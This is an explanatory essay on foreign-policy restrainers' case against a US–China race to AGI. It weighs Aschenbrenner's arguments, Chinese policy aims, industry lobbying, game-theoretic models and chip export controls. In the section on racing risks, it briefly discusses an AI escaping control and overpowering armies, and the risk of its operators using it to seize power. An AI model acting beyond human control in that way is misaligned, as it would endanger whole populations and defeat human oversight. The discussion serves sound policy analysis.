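# The foreign-policy restrainers' case against a US–China AI race

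## Who are the restrainers, and what race do they oppose?

Restraint is the view that the United States should rely less on military force and coercion and more on diplomacy, and should stop seeking global primacy. Its American supporters are called restrainers. Since 2023, a number of them have turned to artificial intelligence (AI), particularly the idea that the United States must beat China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across nearly all mental tasks. They regard such a race as unnecessary and dangerous, and some think it would create the Chinese threat that race advocates fear. Race advocates reply that whoever builds the most powerful AI first could dominate everyone else, and that China should not be the one to do so.

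### Restraint and the security dilemma

The restraint camp grew out of opposition to the Iraq War. Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2024), who read restrainers' work and interviewed sixteen of them for *Competing Visions of Restraint*, count as a restrainer anyone who wants to substantially reduce American military engagement in at least one of Europe, the Middle East and East Asia. This definition is loose enough to include someone who favors restraint on Ukraine and Iran but is a hawk on China.

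The most developed version of restraint rests on realism, the school of international relations that explains how states behave by their power and insecurity in a world with no authority above them. Realist restrainers argue that the United States is already safe because it has two oceans, weak neighbours, a huge and varied economy, and nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike and so deter one. They add that states balance against threats, so when a great power expands its alliances, bases troops near its rivals and fights often, the rivals arm themselves and work together. Stephen Walt, a Harvard professor who sits on the Quincy Institute's board, concludes that the relentless pursuit of power is usually self-defeating.

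The security dilemma underlies this. Steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind, even if neither wants a war. Suppose a country buys missiles purely to deter an attack. Its neighbour can see the missiles but cannot tell why they were bought, so it buys missiles too, and the first country now faces the danger it was worried about.

AI fits the pattern rather well, because the same data centre can train a homework tutor or help to design a weapon, and an outsider cannot easily tell which. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* cites a scholar's point that the AI version of the dilemma is driven by commercial forces that governments do not firmly control. A president who wants to reassure a rival would find it harder to cancel several companies' product plans than to cancel a missile.

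Other restrainers reach similar policies without relying on realism. Libertarians and other classical liberals object that war and preparation for war expand the state and reduce liberty at home. Conservative nationalists worry about what foreign commitments do to American society. Progressives think Washington turns to military tools when the urgent problems, such as climate change and inequality, have no military solution. A libertarian would dislike a vast government AI programme and a progressive would dislike a new cold war, but an answer to one of these objections may not address the other.

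Restrainers are divided over China. Real restrainers of the realist school agree that China is the only country that might dominate its region, and Priebe and colleagues report that most of them would contain it in East Asia, though many would not fight for Taiwan. John Mearsheimer, one of the best-known realists, has concluded that the United States should balance aggressively against China now. Progressives want China's cooperation on climate but also dislike authoritarian power. So although many restrainers oppose an AI race, restraint does not by definition require them to.

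Much of the writing comes from the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, a Washington think tank. Historians and foreign-policy scholars founded it in 2019 and named it after John Quincy Adams, the secretary of state who warned against going abroad "in search of monsters to destroy". In its launch announcement, *Transpartisan Foreign Policy Think Tank and Action Tank Launches in DC*, the institute promised an approach to China that "avoids another cold war" and listed the Open Society Foundation and the Charles Koch Foundation as funders. The Hudson Institute's *The Quincy Institute vs. John Quincy Adams* calls the men behind those foundations, George Soros and Charles Koch, an "unlikely duo". One Democratic and one Republican congressman endorsed the institute. Its online magazine, Responsible Statecraft, publishes outside contributors as well as staff, so an essay there does not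 necessarily represent the institute's position.

Robert Wright, a journalist who wrote *Nonzero*, makes many of the same arguments as the Quincy writers. He edits the NonZero Newsletter, which covers problems that nations can solve only by cooperating. In a podcast episode that Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, ran in June 2026, Wright explained why he considers a race toward superintelligence dangerously destabilizing. The Quincy Institute's list of experts had no entry for him in April 2026, but he has looser links to restraint groups. His newsletter's managing editor, Connor Echols, used to report for Quincy, according to the newsletter's *Politics, human nature, and tips on averting the apocalypse*. Defense Priorities, another restraint group, has a page for Wright but lists no position for him there.

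### The argument for winning

Race advocates come in two main kinds. China hawks see China as a hostile rival that the US should meet mainly with pressure and military strength, and they would want to beat it in AI just as in shipbuilding or batteries. AGI nationalists think AI is a special case. They expect superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human ability in nearly every field, to be a decisive weapon, and they think a US-led coalition must build it first.

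The AGI nationalists' central text is a 165-page essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was responsible for controlling AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he says he had sought outside feedback on a safety document, and that the company says this leaked sensitive information. He published the series on June 4, 2024, according to an early critique in Lawfare (Kannegieter 2024), and launched an AGI investment fund alongside it.

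Aschenbrenner's argument in *Situational Awareness* begins with the claim that superintelligence is near. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", extrapolating from recent progress. The computing power behind leading models was growing a little over threefold a year, and better algorithms added about the same again. Together these make roughly a tenfold gain each year, or ten-thousandfold over four years, before counting the improvements that turn a chatbot into an agent able to work by itself. The four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken AI from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027. After that, in what he calls the intelligence explosion, hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI could do AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

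The next step in Aschenbrenner's argument, and the most important, is military. He concedes that the United States could fall behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles and make it up elsewhere, but argues that superintelligence would be different because it would speed up every other military technology at once. He compares its effect to the technological gap in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in, yet a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years more advanced beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If superintelligent researchers packed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could give as large an advantage as the coalition had. He thinks even a lead of months might be enough in a fast intelligence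 explosion.

Aschenbrenner uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough to dominate every rival, including nuclear powers. He suggests that better sensors might find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories might turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Realist restrainers are calm about the world largely because they believe a nuclear force that can survive a first strike keeps a country safe whatever its rivals do. If superintelligence can neutralize that force, a rival's lead is intolerable and the usual argument for restraint loses its basis. If it cannot, China would still be deterred even if it built superintelligence first and became richer and stronger. Aschenbrenner's mechanisms are plausible, but he does not show that they would work against an enemy who adapts.

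Situational Awareness argues that China could still win the race, although Aschenbrenner rated its best models in mid-2024 no higher than the second tier of American ones. He thought China could do it by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and Huawei's version gave only two to three times less performance per dollar. He expected electricity to limit the largest training clusters more than chips would, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. American labs might hold an algorithmic lead equivalent to a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger, but he thought their security was so poor that Chinese spies could steal the key ideas or copy a finished model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

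Aschenbrenner writes of what will happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party wakes up to AGI. He does not claim that it already has, but he proposes planning on the assumption that it will.

From there he concludes that the free world must win. A dictator with superintelligence could hold power indefinitely, because perfectly obedient robots could police the population and end the threat of coups and popular revolts. Aschenbrenner allows that the Party might behave responsibly abroad, but he would not stake everything on it. He also wants a lead to allow time for safety work. He dismisses an early treaty as "fanciful", and his reason has some force. Cold War arms control left each side thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few more gained little. But if a few months' head start is decisive, a side that cheats can win outright, and both sides know it. He would offer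 China a deal later, once it was clear that the United States would win.

In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the government will have taken charge of AGI in some form by 2027 or 2028. No startup, he argues, could keep out Chinese intelligence or should command such a weapon. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but others were soon asking Congress to make it happen.

### From leadership in AI to a race for AGI

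Washington had been talking about an AI contest with China for years before that. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a fifteen-member body, spent two years on the question and reported in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). The commission's *Final Report* said China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade if trends continued. Its chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* told the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it".

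In 2021, the commission described winning in broad terms. It asked for $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026, chips two generations ahead of China's, more immigration of skilled workers, and tighter export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools. It compared AI to electricity more readily than to any single weapon, rejected the moon race as a model, and left AGI out of its executive summary. It also made two proposals that a restrainer could support: talks with competitors on how AI affects stability in a crisis, and commitments from Russia and China that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

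Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 as an advisory body that reports each year on the security side of trade with China. The first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, published that November, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under this proposal, Congress would give the executive branch broad multiyear authority to contract with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the Pentagon mark that puts an order ahead of other customers' orders. All twelve commissioners, from both parties, voted for the report as a whole, although it offered little evidence that China was racing to AGI, as Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* objected the same day.

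The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain and, in the same sentence, as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The difference matters because Aschenbrenner's military argument depends on superintelligence and on a rapid intelligence explosion leading up to it. A system only as good as people would be enormously useful but would not obviously let a country disarm its rivals. It is unclear whether the commissioners had read his essay, which appeared five months before their report, but their recommendation makes most sense if something like his argument is true.

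The idea spread quickly among people close to the earlier effort. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt funds, went further in a memo to the incoming president. The memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), called for several Manhattan-style programmes in parallel, including an AGI cluster on a military base under a general officer, and promised American "dominance for the next century". It also asked the National Security Council for options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that rivals had turned into weapons against the United States. The memo presents this as defence, but it illustrates the security dilemma, because a planner in Beijing who is unsure which Chinese systems Washington would put in that category might well read it as a reason to hurry.

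### Three claims that can come apart

Restrainers usually make their case against all this in one breath, but it contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One argument is that the race is needless, either because China is not trying to reach AGI first or because the United States could tolerate coming second. If the United States ran a crash programme and China was content to copy the results cheaply a few years later, the programme would be a waste, perhaps a very large one, but it would not have provoked a rival effort or a military crisis.

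Another is that the race makes war or a disastrous accident more likely. Aschenbrenner partly agrees. He expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, because each side would want to disable the other's data centres before the other got too far ahead. He still favours racing because he thinks losing would be worse. To refute him, a restrainer has to show that racing is more dangerous than holding back when China might not.

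The remaining claim is that the race is self-fulfilling, because American talk of a Chinese sprint, and American sprinting, cause China to sprint. A race advocate can grant this too. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a reply that Obsolete printed, points out that a country might provoke a rival into racing and still win easily because it started long before. Gwern's own doubt is about what the winner would do with a year's lead. China's response also need not lead to a confrontation, since China might build power stations and subsidize its industry without changing its military posture.

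If China does begin a large AGI programme, the claim that the race is needless will be harder to defend, while the claim that it is self-fulfilling may look stronger. Hawks will cite the programme as proof of what Beijing always intended, and restrainers will cite it as a reaction to Washington. The order of events and the reasons Chinese officials gave might settle that dispute, but the programme's existence alone could not. Aschenbrenner guessed that leaps in AI capability, surging revenue and trillion-dollar data centres would make the Party take AGI seriously. If he was right, softer language from Washington would have made little difference unless the companies had also slowed down.

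## Is China racing to AGI, and who gains from saying so?

Restrainers who call the race needless usually mean both that the people who warn about China profit from the warning and that China is not trying to reach AGI first. Their essays cover the first point far better than the second. Most of the evidence on Chinese aims comes from journalists and China specialists outside the restraint camp.

Both claims stem from a suspicion of threat inflation, which means presenting a foreign danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, compares the AI race to the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, Pentagon officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. New intelligence then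 showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

### The business of warning about China

The essay on AI chief executives in Responsible Statecraft, written while Donald Trump was out of office, argues that technology firms cite the race to avoid regulation. Its main example is Meta, which spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, a group that called AI regulation "pro-China legislation" in its advertisements. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that officials in Washington who favour regulating AI change their position when he brings up China. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans would not support any meaningful AI regulation because they wanted to preserve American dominance.

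The essay blames race talk for a near-total block on federal legislation. That claim is probably too strong, since many Republicans dislike regulation for other reasons. The industry also used ordinary economic arguments against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models.

Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the practice back to 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. This is the best single piece of evidence for the restrainers, because the claim was specifically about AGI and someone with access to intelligence did not believe it. In 2025, OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned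 China more than 30 times and tied it to every request, including looser copyright rules for training data. Transformer is not a fully independent source, however, because its editor, Shakeel Hashim, worked on the research behind the article and is also the journalist whom Responsible Statecraft quotes on why lobbyists talk about China.

Companies that describe the same race also disagree about policy toward China. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China so that democracies stay ahead, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Nvidia's argument clearly suits its business, which shows that some firms would gain from a milder account of the threat.

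Several restraint writers have written about the defence-technology industry's presence at the Hill and Valley Forum, a yearly meeting of investors, executives and politicians on Capitol Hill. Responsible Statecraft reported that panellists at the 2024 forum called for lighter regulation of the weapons industry and for fully autonomous weapons, arguing that America's enemies might otherwise field them first. The organizer, Jacob Helberg, advised the defence-software company Palantir while sitting on the congressional US–China commission. Critics said he stood to benefit from worse relations between the two countries, which he strongly denied. His two roles matter because he was the commissioner who told Reuters in November 2024 that China was "racing towards AGI". He has since become an under secretary of state.

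By the following year the forum had more than 40 panellists, ten of them members of Congress. Black (2025), in *Welcome to the China Hawk Industrial Complex*, a report for Wright's newsletter, describes Joshua Kushner, an investor in OpenAI, urging the audience to treat the moment as "an absolute crisis" even though America was in first place. In 2026, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Iran is real, but defense techies still prefer war gaming China*, speakers did their best to avoid discussing the war with Iran. A firm that sells weapons for a future war with China would prefer to talk about China, but so would a general who believed China was the greater danger. Responsible Statecraft's *20 unhinged comments heard at an AI conference in DC*, from June 2024, is weaker evidence still, because it is a satirical list of remarks from an AI expo with joke translations.

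The more careful version of the argument appeared in the NonZero Newsletter in November 2024, after Meta opened its Llama model to US defence agencies and Anthropic agreed to supply its Claude models to them through Palantir. Requests for subsidized power plants or loose regulation are more persuasive if they seem to counter a Chinese threat, so the whole industry has an interest in amplifying the fear. But the essay treats the wish of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for democracies to gain military superiority through AI as sincere, and reports that people who know him consider him public-spirited. If that is right, profit alone cannot explain the race.

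The Quincy Institute's 2024 policy brief *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* questions what the new weapons would achieve. Estimates of the venture capital going into military technology ranged from about $6 billion a year to $33 billion in 2022. The brief compares this enthusiasm with the record of earlier "miracle weapons". In Vietnam, the Pentagon built an electronic surveillance network to find enemy forces in the jungle, but they defeated it with fake bridges and other decoys.

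The brief also discusses the 1991 Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's main example of what a technological lead can do. It attributes the coalition's victory more to the volume of bombs and the weakness of Iraq's forces than to precision or networks. Government auditors found that the coalition dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target it destroyed. This weakens his analogy but does not refute his argument, which does not depend on any single weapon.

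These 2024 texts, from the essay on regulation to the Quincy brief, are about military AI, contracts and lobbying. They do not cover whether China is trying to build AGI, so a reader could accept all their claims and still believe that China is racing to build it.

### The commission's missing evidence

Lovely examined the US–China commission's report on the day the commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. The report had 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but he found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States race for it. Nothing in the report supported Helberg's statement to Reuters. Lovely also found basic mistakes, such as repeated references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

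He then turned to the State Council's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, the document Americans most often cite as proof of Chinese ambition. The plan aimed for an AI industry worth one trillion yuan, which he judged only slightly above ordinary market forecasts. That would be an oddly low target for a government that expected AGI to transform the world economy.

Lovely found that the commission had not shown that China was racing to build AGI. This is a serious flaw, because the case for urgency depended on the existence of a rival programme. He added that he was not ruling out that China was rushing to build AGI.

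Replying to Lovely, Gwern relays the impressions of Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk who had met investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024. Hsu found no Chinese Manhattan Project and little interest in one. The leadership was more worried about chips, Taiwan and an ageing population, and people felt a "quiet confidence" that China could catch up cheaply a few years after any American breakthrough. This account is second-hand and two years old, so it may be out of date.

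### What Beijing wants from AI

Later evidence points mostly the same way. China's AI+ Initiative, the main national strategy since summer 2025, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It focuses on spreading AI through the economy, and the state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government also hasn't tried to pool the country's computing power, a step that a state-led push for AGI would almost certainly require.

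Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), he says they want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services, with particular emphasis on robots. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki 2025) reports a similar view from an AI expert at a leading Chinese university, who said at a meeting in Tokyo that some interest in AGI exists but does not drive Party policy. One unnamed academic's account is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the published plans.

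China is competing in AI. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* quotes Xi Jinping's call to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, and the AI+ framework describes the technology as a new focus of international competition. Chan himself describes one Chinese programme, the drive to make advanced chips without foreign suppliers, as "Manhattan Project-like". The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) goes further and argues that China has applied the original project's lessons about talent and steady research funding to AI in general. But a country can do that without aiming for AGI, because good scientists and reliable budgets would help a robotics industry just as much.

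China's AI companies are more ambitious about AGI than the state is. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they seek it. But they spend far less than American companies. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, whereas Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone. Restrainers should be cautious with these figures, because Chinese firms have less capital and cannot freely buy the best chips, so their low spending may reflect a lack of means as much as a lack of desire.

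The Chinese term for AGI translates more closely as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and several prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. A Chinese executive who promises AGI may therefore mean something different from the automated researchers in Aschenbrenner's forecast.

China's official language on AGI has shifted a little. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this as non-committal, which seems fair, but the previous summer's AI+ Initiative contained no such phrase. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that favours firm competition with China, finds in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, "at least not yet".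 This describes China's position better than Helberg's claim or a flat denial does.

### The size of the American lead

How close China is to the US in AI is a separate question from whether it wants to reach AGI first. A country can be a few months behind without trying to win, or years behind despite being desperate to.

In April 2026 Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American frontier. That July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* that K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.2, nearly matched the leading American systems at lower cost, and that China was "no longer nine months behind".

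Released models are an imperfect measure because a laboratory may be holding back a stronger one. Some Chinese progress also comes from distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one, though Chan thinks this is only part of the explanation and credits Chinese laboratories with real innovations. The underlying American advantage is computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that this advantage leads to better models, while China is more likely to lead in applications. The safest estimate is that the United States leads by some months because it has much more hardware.

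Such a narrow gap weakens the claim that China is too far behind to matter. It also lets restrainers argue that sprinting may not widen the gap. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, who are not restrainers, make this argument in detail in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). They argue that AI knowledge leaks through publications, poached staff, theft and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), so a leader who speeds up tends to speed up its followers too. Their example is o1, OpenAI's first model to gain ability by reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI kept the method quiet, but the release showed rivals that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Anthropic has since traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributes to three Chinese companies.

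Stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have leaked much more slowly, giving their owners leads that lasted decades, because they depend on factories and skills that nobody can download. Arbel and Tokson place AI models among the technologies that leak faster. They allow that a system able to improve itself might turn a small lead into a durable one, but expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it. Aschenbrenner expects the opposite, and their disagreement bears directly on whether America could tolerate coming second.

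### What hawks can say in reply

A threat can be real even if some people profit from it. Arms makers profited from the war against Hitler, who was still dangerous. The same would be true of China if, as the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues, the Chinese Communist Party is investing in military and technological capabilities for goals fundamentally at odds with American ones, including planning an invasion of Taiwan.

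This reply succeeds against the lobbying essays if they are meant to prove that China is harmless. Motives are a reason to ask for evidence but cannot replace it. Motives are also hard to judge. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* reports that Aschenbrenner's investment fund, by then worth $45 billion, collapsed in July 2026. The fund gave him an interest in spreading his forecast, but it also suggests that he believed it. However, the reply cannot establish a race to AGI. Chinese designs on Taiwan are a reason to worry about missiles, ships and AI used for targeting, whether or not Beijing is interested in superintelligence.

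Hawks can also say that Beijing's aims may change quickly, which is harder to answer. The Party can redirect money and talent without first winning a public argument, Chinese companies already know most of the methods, and China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. The Heritage Foundation says Xi has already ordered "full-speed ahead", though an order to go faster with AI could just as easily mean more robots and cheaper software.

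If China suddenly decided to race to AGI, its limited supply of advanced chips would slow it down. According to Chan, Chinese foundries hope to raise their output of advanced wafers from 20,000 to 100,000 a year within one or two years. But they must use older equipment that wastes many chips, and China's own version of the most advanced chipmaking machine is probably years from commercial use. Washington would therefore likely have some warning. Whether it would be enough depends again on how much AI progress speeds up further progress, and a hawk who expects an intelligence explosion within months will not want to wait for proof that China is racing.

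The last reply is that secret work may leave little public trace, so the absence of AGI from official plans proves nothing. This is true of algorithms, since a small team could discover a better training method and tell nobody. It is less convincing for a whole AGI programme, because race advocates themselves expect AGI to need enormous data centres, power stations and chip orders, which are hard to hide. Outsiders can follow China's chip programme, for comparison, through its foundries, its production targets and the five-year plan's call for "extraordinary measures". If AGI needed much less hardware, secrecy would be easier, but America's greater spending would also offer less protection.

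Secrecy can also make a rival look stronger than it is, as it did with Soviet missiles until better intelligence settled the dispute over them. For AGI, CNAS recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs.

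## Would racing create the danger it is meant to prevent?

Most of the evidence suggests that Beijing is not trying to reach AGI first, but American policy might persuade it to try. Restrainers describe a loop that they see as a security dilemma. American officials declare a race and say that the winner will dominate. Chinese leaders take this as a bid for dominance, so they spend more on AI and keep more of the work secret. The American officials then cite the spending and secrecy as proof that they were right.

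Executives such as Sam Altman warn security officials and regulators in Washington about Chinese AI. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* points out that Chinese leaders can read these warnings too. If they came to believe that a country left behind in AI would never catch up, they would have a strong reason to develop it faster.

The loop can break at several points. Beijing might dismiss the warnings as a sales pitch, as one American official dismissed Altman's, or it might want to respond but lack the chips. It might also prefer to race whatever Washington says, in which case American talk doesn't affect its decision.

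### Would China hold back if America did?

Suppose each government chooses once between racing and holding back, and scores each outcome, with higher scores better. The scores below are only illustrative. The two columns differ only in whether a government would rather race alone or have nobody race.

| Outcome for one government | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
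| It races alone | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the other side holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so holding back is better when p is above one half. A government that is 70 percent sure its rival will hold back expects 3.1 from restraint and 2.7 from racing, so it holds back. If the rival's leaders then give speeches about winning and the government's confidence falls to 30 percent, restraint is worth 1.9 and racing 2.3, so the government races, although it would still prefer that neither side did.

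In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint scores 1 + 2p and racing scores 2 + 2p, so racing is better by 1 whatever p is. A government in this position would race anyway, so speeches cannot make it race and reassurance cannot stop it. The race is therefore self-fulfilling only if Beijing starts out in the trust dilemma. American talk could also change the scores by convincing Beijing that it would gain more than it had thought by racing while the United States showed restraint, but this too assumes that China would otherwise have held back.

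In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which even a government that cared only about its own security would prefer that nobody raced. They write about AI risk and are not part of the restraint camp, but they adopt the realist assumption that states put survival first. They grant Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, but argue that it would also create three large dangers. Losing control of a system that can overpower every army would be a catastrophe for the country that built it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people running it, in a company or a security agency, could use it to take over their own country. Rivals would also have good reason to attack the project before it was finished.

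They add that neither side would need perfect monitoring. In their example, a government scores 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if only it races, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. It should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

This is too optimistic, because the answer also depends on how bad it is to be the only one holding back. A country facing a rival's superintelligence might lose its independence. If the score for restraint alone in the table's trust dilemma is therefore lowered from 1 to −20, the government needs to be about 96 percent confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. The premise of a decisive advantage supports lowering the score in this way. Katzke and Futerman could answer that mutual racing would be nearly as disastrous, and if it scored −18, the required confidence would drop to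 two thirds. But then the case for restraint depends on mutual racing being almost as bad as losing, which AGI nationalists deny.

In another of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, which it considers as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States would go ahead. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent.

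Not every critic of the race thinks it is a trust dilemma. The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who wants a mutual agreement, calling the race "a classic prisoner's dilemma". If Tegmark is right, reassurance will not be enough, and an agreement would need penalties that make cheating unattractive.

### Less care and more reason to strike

A race could be dangerous even if it were not self-fulfilling, partly because each side would take less care. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI if the alternative were falling behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leading physicists, set the acceptable risk at three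 in a million.

Katzke and Futerman think that if AI can give one country a decisive advantage, an accident is both more likely and more serious. Rivals would keep up with gradual improvement, so a decisive advantage would require AI to improve too fast for them to follow. Researchers would then have very little time to check whether their methods of control still worked.

The other danger is that the side falling behind attacks. There are only a few ways to race without provoking an attack, and Katzke and Futerman find none of them reassuring. If China has not noticed what is at stake, it has no reason to attack, but the United States also has nobody to race. Hiding the project would be hard, given the data centres and electricity it would need. China might also refrain from attacking because it thinks it can win, but then it must be close behind, and the United States has no time to spare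 for safety. Better security would not solve the problem either, because China would have more reason to sabotage American research if it could no longer steal it.

There is little evidence that states would attack the leader in an AI race. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly attacked the leader, but players in a war game do not face the consequences of a real attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China got the bomb. Leaders might be more willing to order a cyberattack on a data centre, though, because it would be much less drastic than bombing a nuclear site.

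### What chip controls have done

Export controls are the best available test of the claim that racing creates the danger it is meant to prevent, because Washington has used them to try to slow Chinese AI. Jake Werner, a Quincy Institute researcher, would expect them to provoke China. His *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.–China Relations* (2023) distinguishes competition, which can be healthy, from exclusion, an attempt to cut the other side off. He says exclusion "necessarily leads to conflict" in any field that matters.

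In *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction (Robert Wright & Dan Hendrycks)*, Wright argues that the chip export controls are self-defeating, partly because of Taiwan, where TSMC makes the world's most advanced AI chips. While China could buy those chips, an invasion that wrecked TSMC's factories would have hurt China too. Wright says the controls removed much of that deterrent, and that if America drew close to AGI, destroying the factories could even become a Chinese goal. His reasoning is sound, but it does not show how much the risk of war has risen. Beijing wants Taiwan mainly for political reasons, and access to AI chips was only one of many reasons not to invade.

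His other complaint is that the controls backfire. The topics of his 2026 appearance on the podcast Sinica included "the chip-control backfire" and "But China!", the talking point he thinks is most likely to lead Americans astray. There is good evidence of a backfire in chipmaking. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the controls "clearly accelerated" China's drive to make its own chips. Huawei's executives have openly acknowledged American policy's role in this, according to *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* in Tech Policy Press.

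But CSIS also calls the drive "long-standing", so even if the controls sped it up, they did not necessarily start it. The controls have also partly worked, as some of their critics admit. Foreign Policy in Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* accepts that they delayed China's access to the most advanced chipmaking by several years. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* expects Chinese firms to keep relying on American computing power in the short term, because China cannot make enough good chips of its own.

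Both sides cited DeepSeek's R1, the company's answer to OpenAI's o1, which upset the American stock market in January 2025. Wright's *America's Self-Defeating Chip War on China* (2025) argues that R1 exposed a "fundamental flaw" in the chip export controls. If a Chinese laboratory could nearly match OpenAI without the best chips, denying it those chips had achieved little. Supporters of the controls replied that DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia chips, and CNAS's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's founder called the controls the company's biggest constraint. These supporters argue that DeepSeek would have done even better with more hardware, so Washington should tighten the controls.

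R1 cannot settle the matter, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built without the controls. The founder's remark is fairly strong evidence that they hurt the company, since he was well placed to know. However, Washington's reaction fits the restrainers' loop well, because a Chinese success achieved under American pressure became a reason for America to race harder. Turkel reports in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race* that President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" and said the country should be "laser-focused" on winning.

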